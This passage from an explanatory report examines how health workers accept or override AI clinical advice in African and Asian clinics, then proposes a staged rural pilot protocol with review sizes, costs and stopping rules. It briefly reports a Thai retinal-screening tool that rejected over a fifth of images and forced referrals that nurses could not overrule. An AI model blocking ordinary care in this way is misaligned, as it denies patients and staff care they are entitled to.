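Because the same worker wrote both plans for the same patient, differences between workers or patients can't explain a change between the plans. But some workers might have improved their plans on a second look even without advice, and the study had no group that revised without it. The workers also knew their plans would not affect the patient's treatment. In 77% of cases, they said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician, so many cases were harder than those they would usually manage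 alone.

In response to the advice, the workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

Clinicians reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, yet 56% of those who answered a final survey agreed that it sometimes made errors. To report an error during a visit, they had to write an explanation, which may have discouraged reporting. A clinic that relied on such reports to monitor its tool would greatly underestimate the number of errors.

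### What the laboratory tests showed

Abaluck and colleagues also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia to patients whose symptoms and age or sex made a test relevant, which let them check whether the advice led workers to test the right people. In this table, "missed" means the patient tested positive but the plan did not include the test.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anemia |
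|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Test ordered before advice | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Test ordered after advice | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Test ordered by physician | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Missed before advice | 0.3% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Missed after advice | 0.5% | 3.4% | 9.8% |

The advice reduced unnecessary malaria testing, which was useful because the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare. It increased testing for the other two conditions, but the extra tests found almost no new cases. Workers added 27 anemia tests after reading the advice, and only one was positive. Testing every eligible patient with symptoms found anemia in about 11%, so the model's advice didn't seem to direct tests to the right patients, although 27 tests are too few to be sure.

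In one malaria case, a clinician received good advice and made the plan worse. The model's advice was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The clinician removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug, and the patient's test turned out to be positive. A log would record that the clinician changed the plan after reading the advice, but the change was the opposite of the recommendation.

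### Which recommendations the workers followed

The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient to the worker's plan. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have done so, 35% would have moved the plan further away, and the effect of the other 12% was unclear.

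Workers followed 34% of the recommendations overall. Dividing the published averages gives the share that they followed of each type.

| Type of recommendation | Followed if closer to physician's plan | Followed if further away |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |

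Judged against the physician's plan, the workers rejected 66% of the bad advice (the catch rate) and 63% of the good advice (the mistaken override rate), so their vetoes did little to separate the two.

Workers showed some skill in choosing among recommendations about prescriptions and advice to patients, where they did clearly better than they did overall. Their average was lower partly because they seldom acted on recommendations about history and examination, most of which would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Following those might have meant questioning or examining the patient again.

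The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard. The physicians missed nearly all the anemia cases too, so a correct recommendation to test for anemia could still count as moving the plan further from theirs. This makes the laboratory results an important check, and they also show little benefit from the advice.

### Why note reviewers and on-site physicians disagreed

The on-site physicians found something wrong with about 64% of the original plans. The advice lowered that share by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. It reduced the share of plans with a missing medication by 2.5 points but increased the number of tests that the physicians considered useless.

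Three academic physicians at a university and teaching hospital in Kano then reviewed the cases of 59 of the same patients. Two of them rated each case from the written notes, and they were much more impressed.

| | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's advice | −16 points | −4 points (not significant) |
| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |
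| Revised plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |

Abaluck and colleagues chose these 59 cases because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. This selection explains the physicians' high error rate in the table. It should also have made improvement easier to find in their ratings, because some of the worst scores for the original plans were probably too harsh by chance.

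Missing information may be one reason for the disagreement, though this explanation fits the Kenyan reviews better than the Nigerian one. A reviewer who reads only notes can't see what the health worker failed to ask, and may mistake a fuller note for better care. The academic reviewers in Kano also had the on-site physician's notes and all the test results, so they knew much of what the health worker had missed.

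Abaluck and colleagues looked through the cases and found that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seemed to account for the difference. The model prompted health workers to do more for these patients, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had four years of postgraduate training in family medicine, so they may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in with another complaint would keep taking blood pressure drugs.

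Nobody followed the patients to see what happened to their blood pressure, so the study can't show whether the reviewers or the on-site physicians were right. The physicians may have undervalued advice that could prevent strokes years later, a benefit that a 14-day trial like the Kenyan one would also miss. It's also possible that the revised plans looked good but would have achieved little for those patients.

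Prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The on-site physicians correctly guessed which plan was the revised one slightly more often than chance, but they tended to give higher ratings to plans they thought a model had influenced. Accounting for their guesses barely changed the results.

Incomplete notes affected the model's advice. Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's record of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, left the rest of the plan unchanged, and ran the model again. Its recommendations about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so better notes would solve only part of the problem.

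## How a protocol could be piloted in rural clinics

A rural clinic often has one health worker on duty and no specialist to ask. Many override protocols assume someone else can settle a disagreement, as arbitration panels do in breast screening. A worker who doubts a tool's output may also lack the test that would show whether it is correct, or the connection needed to send a question elsewhere. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rural nurse might treat more than 70 patients a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than seven minutes per patient, including any time spent checking the tool.

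Errors also do more harm when a clinic is far from a hospital. A family may lose a day's wages traveling because of a false alarm, and a child whose illness the clinic misses may not see another clinician until it is too late.

### Thai nurses and the photographs the tool refused

In Thailand's screening program for diabetic eye disease, nurses photograph the retina and a specialist elsewhere reads the image. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found that results for normal-looking photographs typically took one to two weeks. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message, but replies still usually took days. A Google tool was appealing because it could read the photographs within minutes.

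MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to assess, often because nurses had taken them in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye, but they could not overrule the referral. The observers noted the nurses' frustration but did not record an override rate.

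Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a better default, in which specialists review unreadable images before anyone refers the patient. A rural protocol needs a similar rule for every case the tool can't assess.

Some of the nurses hoped the tool would support them against doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. A nurse in that position might find it just as hard to convince a doctor that the tool was wrong.

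Specialist review isn't always reliable. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) studied 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where regional specialists re-read every image as a safety check. The tool detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists detected 84.8%, with almost the same specificity. These figures compare two sets of readings, so they don't show how many of the tool's errors the specialists corrected. But they are a reason to check the remote clinician's decisions as well as the tool's.

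### Tuberculosis flags in Chinese township clinics

The World Health Organization has endorsed software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over, according to Min, Halton and colleagues (2025), in *Scanned*. The software is most useful where expert readers are scarce, and one study in such a place counted overrides.

*Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,705 outpatients at 13 township health centers in Henan, China. Local radiologists read each X-ray, then saw the software's result and gave a final diagnosis. Experts re-read the X-rays on which the radiologists and the software disagreed. By the experts' standard, the radiologists found 25 of 76 tuberculosis cases before seeing the software's result, and the software found 70.

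The radiologists accepted only 30 of the 226 tuberculosis flags that the software had raised and they had not. Most of these flags were false, so most of the rejections were right. But the radiologists had missed 51 cases on their own and the software had missed only six in total, so at least 45 of these flags were correct. Even if all 30 accepted flags were correct, the radiologists rejected at least 15 other correct ones. Their final readings found at most 55 of the 76 cases (72%), compared with the software's 92%.

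Cao and colleagues think the radiologists lacked confidence in the software. If so, showing each radiologist a few cases they missed but the software found might help. The study can't reveal cases that both missed, because the experts did not re-read X-rays on which the radiologist and the software agreed.

A larger study, *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, covered 93,319 patients in county and township facilities in Yichang, also in China. The software detected 159 more confirmed cases than radiologists had. Because the comparison was retrospective, it measures what the software could add but not whether radiologists would have accepted its flags.

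Other programs give clinicians even less chance to override the software. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (Phillips, Galvan and colleagues, 2026) describes screening by Médecins Sans Frontières in a poor district of Manila, where a radiologist reads only the X-rays that score above a threshold and nobody reads the rest. People with symptoms still give a sputum sample whatever their score, so their disease can be found even if the software misses it. This safeguard would also suit a rural clinic because it doesn't need a specialist to overrule the software.

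### Rural programs in Kenya and Rwanda

In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) tested a tool in public hospitals in Bungoma, a rural Kenyan county. Staff used it for more than 500 newborns. They had to acknowledge, modify or reject each recommendation before continuing, and the software logged their choice.

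Those logs could have shown how often staff rejected bad advice, but Kuria and colleagues don't report any override results. Reviewers judged the advice incorrect in 10% of 118 selected scenarios. The tool cited the right part of the national protocol in 96% of them, so some of the incorrect advice came with a correct citation. Staff worked entirely offline in 35% of sessions. The software stored their entries until a connection returned, but Kuria and colleagues don't explain whether or how a model of that size produced new advice without one.

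A Rwandan study gives rejection rates for an offline tool, though one that follows fixed rules instead of using AI. Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, studied 32 mostly rural health centers where nurses treat sick children. Nurses rejected about 25% of the diagnoses the tool proposed. They seldom rejected an antibiotic it recommended, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were ones it had not proposed. Counting only rejected recommendations would therefore miss many overrides.

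Nurses also bypassed the tool altogether in some visits. They completed only about 70% of visits in the software, partly because they also had to fill in paper registers and insurance forms. The study team lost about 3% of clinic days because no trained health worker was available, and less than 1% to power or computer problems. A protocol that depends on one trained nurse may therefore fail more often because that nurse is away than because of a power or computer problem.

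### A proposed protocol

The protocol proposed below draws on these studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It is meant for a clinic with one worker on duty and a language model on a tablet.

1. The worker examines the patient and records a diagnosis and a plan.
2. The tool responds. If it can't assess the case, the screen says so and names the missing information.
3. The worker keeps or changes the plan and taps one reason.
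4. If the worker and the tool dangerously disagree, the tablet sends the case to a remote clinician, who must call within 15 minutes.
5. If the call doesn't come or the link fails, the worker follows a written default.

The worker taps a reason for accepting as well as for overriding, so that neither is quicker. For accepting, the choices could be "I already planned this" and "I changed my plan." For overriding, they could be:

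- I found something that isn't in the record.
- The test or drug isn't available.
- The patient can't travel or pay.
- The tool misread my notes.
- I disagree for another reason.

If workers keep choosing "The test or drug isn't available," the clinic may need supplies more than it needs better software.

Workers face no penalty for overriding the tool. Supervisors may discuss cases with a worker but may not rank workers by how often they override, because a ranking like the one in Nairobi counts a justified override as a failure. The clinic's owner should also agree in writing to support a worker who overrides in good faith. This agreement can't prevent a lawsuit, but it addresses Brey and colleagues' concern that AI without clear accountability can shift liability onto already strained staff.

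### What counts as a dangerous disagreement

Before the pilot begins, its doctors should write a short list of the disagreements between worker and tool that count as dangerous. The list would include cases where only one of the two recommends urgent referral, and cases where the worker believes the tool's recommended treatment could cause serious harm.

Suppose a nurse examines a three-year-old with a cough and records a cold. The tool flags the recorded breathing rate as high and advises urgent referral for possible severe pneumonia. The nurse counts again, gets a normal rate and thinks the child was crying during the first count. She taps "I found something that isn't in the record." Because the disagreement concerns urgent referral, a remote clinician calls, hears about the second count and asks her to check the child's oxygen level. The log keeps the nurse's first plan, the tool's advice,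 the clinician's decision and the final plan separately so a reviewer can later judge each one.

The list of disagreements that require a call has to be short because remote clinicians are scarce. If a clinic sees 70 patients a day and 3% of visits produce a dangerous disagreement, it will make about two calls a day. Ten such clinics would make 21 calls, which would take three and a half hours of a remote clinician's time at 10 minutes each. If the tool escalated 40% of visits, roughly the share of Nairobi visits that ended in a red alert before coaching, the ten clinics would make 280 calls a day, which would take almost 47 hours.

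### When nobody answers

Each clinic needs a printed default for when the tablet, the network or the remote clinician is unavailable. If the tool never responded, the worker treats the patient under national guidelines, as before the pilot. If it did respond and its disagreement with the worker is dangerous, the worker follows the more cautious plan, which usually means referral. For any other disagreement, the worker follows their own plan. The worker never has to give a treatment they believe is unsafe.

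Referring when in doubt is safer only if patients can get to a hospital. In the Rwandan study, fewer than 15% of the children whom nurses referred had been admitted by the seventh day. Some may have recovered or not needed a bed, but Kulinkina and colleagues regard patients' failure to reach the hospital as a real problem. The default should therefore include a call to the family the next day and, if possible, money for transport.

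Fast results may help too. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* cites a Rwandan eye-screening trial in which 51.5% of patients attended their referral when they heard the AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they waited for a human grader.

### Stage one: shadow mode

The pilot would start by running the tool in shadow mode on real visits. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned something similar in two Rwandan districts, using recordings of community health workers' consultations.

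Local testing matters because a tool's accuracy can vary widely from place to place. The tuberculosis software in Henan had a specificity of 94.5%. Cao and colleagues cite a study of the same version in Ho Chi Minh City, where specificity was only 41% at a threshold that gave a sensitivity of 95.5%. *The Case for Local AI Development* describes a similar problem among southern African ex-miners, many of whom have silicosis, a dust-related lung disease that can look like tuberculosis on an X-ray. According to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, the World Health Organization recommends that programs set the threshold for each population.

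Reviewers could examine 600 shadow-mode visits. If the tool were wrong in 7.8% of them, they would find about 47 wrong outputs and could estimate the error rate to within about 2 percentage points. They would also learn how many calls the tool would generate and how often the link fails.

Hiding the advice creates an ethical problem when the advice may be right, as in the case of the young adult in Nairobi who died. A clinician on the pilot team should therefore read the hidden danger alerts the same day and phone the clinic about any that seem correct. These calls slightly change usual care, but that is better than leaving a credible warning unread.

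### Stage two: a few supervised clinics

Next, about 16 workers at four clinics would use the full protocol, with a supervisor on site for the first weeks. The team would measure:

- the catch rate and the mistaken override rate;
- how often the final plan was better or worse than the worker's first plan;
- the length of visits and the number of patients who leave without care;
- how many calls the remote clinician answers on time, and how often that clinician is right.

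DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, suits this stage. Kuria and colleagues followed it in Bungoma and describe early evaluation as a test of feasibility, accuracy and fit with the workflow before larger trials. But they logged overrides without publishing the results. The pilot's plan should therefore commit the team to publishing every count in the table of right and wrong outputs that clinicians accepted or rejected.

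### Stage three: randomization by clinic

If the second stage goes well, the team would randomly assign more clinics to the protocol or to usual care. The Nairobi trial randomized individual clinical officers, but Agweyu and colleagues could not fully prevent staff at the same clinic from exchanging ideas, which can hide a tool's effect. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* reports a trial in Tanzania that randomized clinics instead and included 44,306 children.

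Both groups of clinics should get the same tests and equipment. In Rwanda, the clinics with the tool also received oxygen meters, blood tests and regular mentoring. Antibiotic prescribing fell from 70.5% to 24.5% of completed visits, but we can't tell from the study how much of the drop came from the software.

This stage needs many clinics to show whether patients do better. In Rwanda, about 13% of children receiving routine care had not improved after a week or had gone to a hospital without a referral. Detecting a fall to 10% with the usual 80% power would take about 1,770 children in each group if each child's result were independent. But children at the same clinic tend to have similar results. With 500 children per clinic and even the weak clustering that Kulinkina and colleagues found for this outcome, each group would need about 10,600 children, or 22 clinics.

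### How many visits the team has to review

Measuring the catch rate takes fewer patients, but most visits contribute nothing to it because the tool is right. The number of wrong outputs needed to estimate a share *c* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *d*².

*n* is largest when *c* is 50%, so 50% is the safe assumption. For a margin of error of 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 wrong outputs. Agweyu and colleagues found a 7.8% rate of harmful advice in Nairobi. At that rate, reviewers would have to examine about 1,230 visits to find 96 such errors.

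That figure treats every wrong output as independent, but a careful worker will catch many errors and a hurried one few. The design effect corrects for this:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

Here *m* is the number of wrong outputs per worker, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of variation that comes from differences between workers. With eight wrong outputs per worker and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.35, so the team needs about 130 wrong outputs. Finding them takes about 1,670 reviewed visits, or about 100 for each of 16 workers.

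An ICC of 0.05 may be too low. For antibiotic prescribing in Rwanda, the ICC between clinics was about 0.3 in a comparison of separate groups of clinics and 0.09 in a before-and-after comparison of the same clinics. Skill at catching errors may vary in similar ways, though it isn't the same as prescribing habits. With an ICC of 0.3, the pilot would need about 300 wrong outputs across 37 workers, and more than 3,800 reviewed visits.

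The number also grows as tools improve. This table keeps the design effect at 1.35 and uses a cost of US$9.17 per expert assessment, which is what Rutunda, Williams and colleagues paid in Rwanda (*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, 2026).

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Visits to review | Cost of one review each |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 1,670 | $15,300 |
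| 4% | 3,250 | $29,800 |
| 2% | 6,500 | $59,600 |
| 1% | 13,000 | $119,200 |

At a 1% error rate, a small pilot can't measure the catch rate on real visits with useful precision.

### Reviewing a sample without distorting it

To save money, the team could review every override but only a sample of the accepted outputs, then correct for the different sampling rates. Suppose workers override 200 of 1,000 outputs. Reviewers check all 200 and find that 20 were wrong. They also check 200 of the 800 accepted outputs and find 10 wrong. Because they checked only a quarter of the accepted outputs, they would count those 10 as 40, for an estimated total of 60 errors.

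The reviewers found 10 wrong outputs in the quarter of accepted outputs they saw, so the full 800 probably contain about 40. The estimated catch rate is therefore 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or 33%. Dividing 20 by 30 would overstate it at 67% because that leaves out the errors in the unreviewed outputs. Reviewing 400 visits instead of 1,000 saves about $5,500 but makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on those 10 errors.

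Reviewers should judge the tool's advice before they learn whether the worker accepted it. A second reviewer should check some of the same visits, since reviewers' standards differ. If the reviewers find that a patient received harmful care, someone has to contact that patient at once.

### Testing the veto on practice cases

A cheaper way to measure how often clinicians catch the tool's errors is to plant errors in clinician training. The errors should appear only there, because planting one in a real patient's record would risk the harm that the clinician's veto is meant to prevent.

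Each of the 16 workers could complete 24 practice cases, eight of them with wrong advice. That would give 128 wrong outputs, almost as many as 1,670 real visits would produce. At three minutes per case, the session would take each worker a little over an hour. The cases should vary between workers, because testing everyone on the same eight errors would show little about how workers handle others. A trainer should explain every error at the end of the session so that nobody remembers the wrong advice as correct.

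Some of these errors should be ones the tool actually made, since planted errors may be too easy to spot. The team would already have about 47 from shadow mode and could use them as practice cases after removing the patients' details. Workers may still be more alert in training than at the end of a day with 70 patients, so the team should compare the practice results with those from the reviewed visits.

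### When to stop, and who decides

The worker on duty can switch the tool off at their clinic at any time without asking permission. The pilot's clinical lead can switch it off everywhere. Only an independent safety board can allow it to restart, and the vendor has no vote. If the vendor changes the model, the tool returns to shadow mode, because the earlier results came from a different version.

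The protocol has to include these powers because a regulator may not provide them. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the Nairobi tool was outside its scope, although an ethics committee and the county authorities approved the trial. Agweyu and colleagues reported serious adverse events to the safety board and others within 48 hours, and the board held an early review after 1,000 patients. The researchers set no formal rules for stopping the trial early if the tool proved effective, since it only advised clinicians.

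A rural pilot should have its first safety review sooner. At the Nairobi rates, 200 visits would include about 16 harmful recommendations, and workers would follow about nine of them at least partly. The board could meet after those 200 visits and then monthly. The pilot would pause if:

- a patient dies or suffers serious harm, and wrong advice from the tool may have contributed;
- reviewers find 15 or more wrong outputs in a random block of 100 visits;
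- remote clinicians miss the 15-minute limit in more than one in ten dangerous disagreements in a week;
- patients start leaving without care because visits take too long.

The limit of 15 wrong outputs is a compromise. If the true error rate stayed at 7.8%, only about 1% of 100-visit blocks would reach the limit by chance. If the rate doubled, about 60% of blocks would reach it, so the team would probably notice within two blocks. With a stricter limit, the team would notice a problem sooner but would also interrupt the pilot more often when the error rate had not risen.

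The team should not move to the third stage if workers reject right and wrong outputs at nearly the same rate, as they did in Kano. It should also check that the workers' overrides prevent more harm than they cause, using the break-even rule and weighting misses more heavily than false alarms.

### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

The software would be the cheapest part of the pilot. The model cost about $0.04 per patient in the Nairobi trial. At that rate, it would cost $67 for 1,670 visits, while reviewing those visits would cost more than 200 times as much. With the 600 shadow-mode reviews, the total review cost would be about $20,800, not including tablets, training, supervision and the remote clinicians' pay.

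Review on this scale makes sense for a pilot but not for a whole country. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked a model one question every working day, checking all the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even if reviewers were paid a tenth of what they paid their experts. A national program would have to review a small random sample and use the pilot's results to decide its size.

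The burden on staff is a more serious objection. In the first Nairobi study of automatic alerts, the median visit was 3.4 minutes longer with the tool. For a nurse with 70 patients, that would add almost four hours to the day. In the later trial, the median visit was 11 minutes with and without the tool, so a delay isn't inevitable, but a rural pilot shouldn't assume it will avoid one. The pilot could start with sick children under five only, and the tablet should replace a paper form rather than add to the paperwork. If neither is possible, the clinic probably isn't ready for the protocol.

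Remote clinicians could spend the time these calls take treating patients instead. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and many countries have fewer doctors to spare. The pilot should therefore compare each remote decision with the worker's plan and the tool's advice. If the calls rarely improve on the worker's plan, the program should drop them.

The strongest argument against the pilot is that a clinic may need other things more. Rutunda and colleagues hired senior nurses to answer community health workers' questions, at $3.80 per answer. The $15,300 for reviewing 1,670 visits could pay for about 4,000 of these answers. Experts rated the models' answers higher than the nurses', although a nurse on the phone can ask a follow-up question.

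Tests may help even more. After the Rwandan clinics began using the tool along with routine hemoglobin and growth measurements, nurses diagnosed anemia in about 8% of children instead of almost none, and malnutrition in about 5% instead of less than 0.5%. Without a hemoglobin test, a worker cannot diagnose anemia reliably or tell whether the tool is right about it.

A clinic that lacks basic tests, a second trained worker or a way to get patients to a hospital should spend its money on those first. The pilot should run in clinics that have all three but no experienced colleague on site, because workers there can check the tool's advice and act on it.
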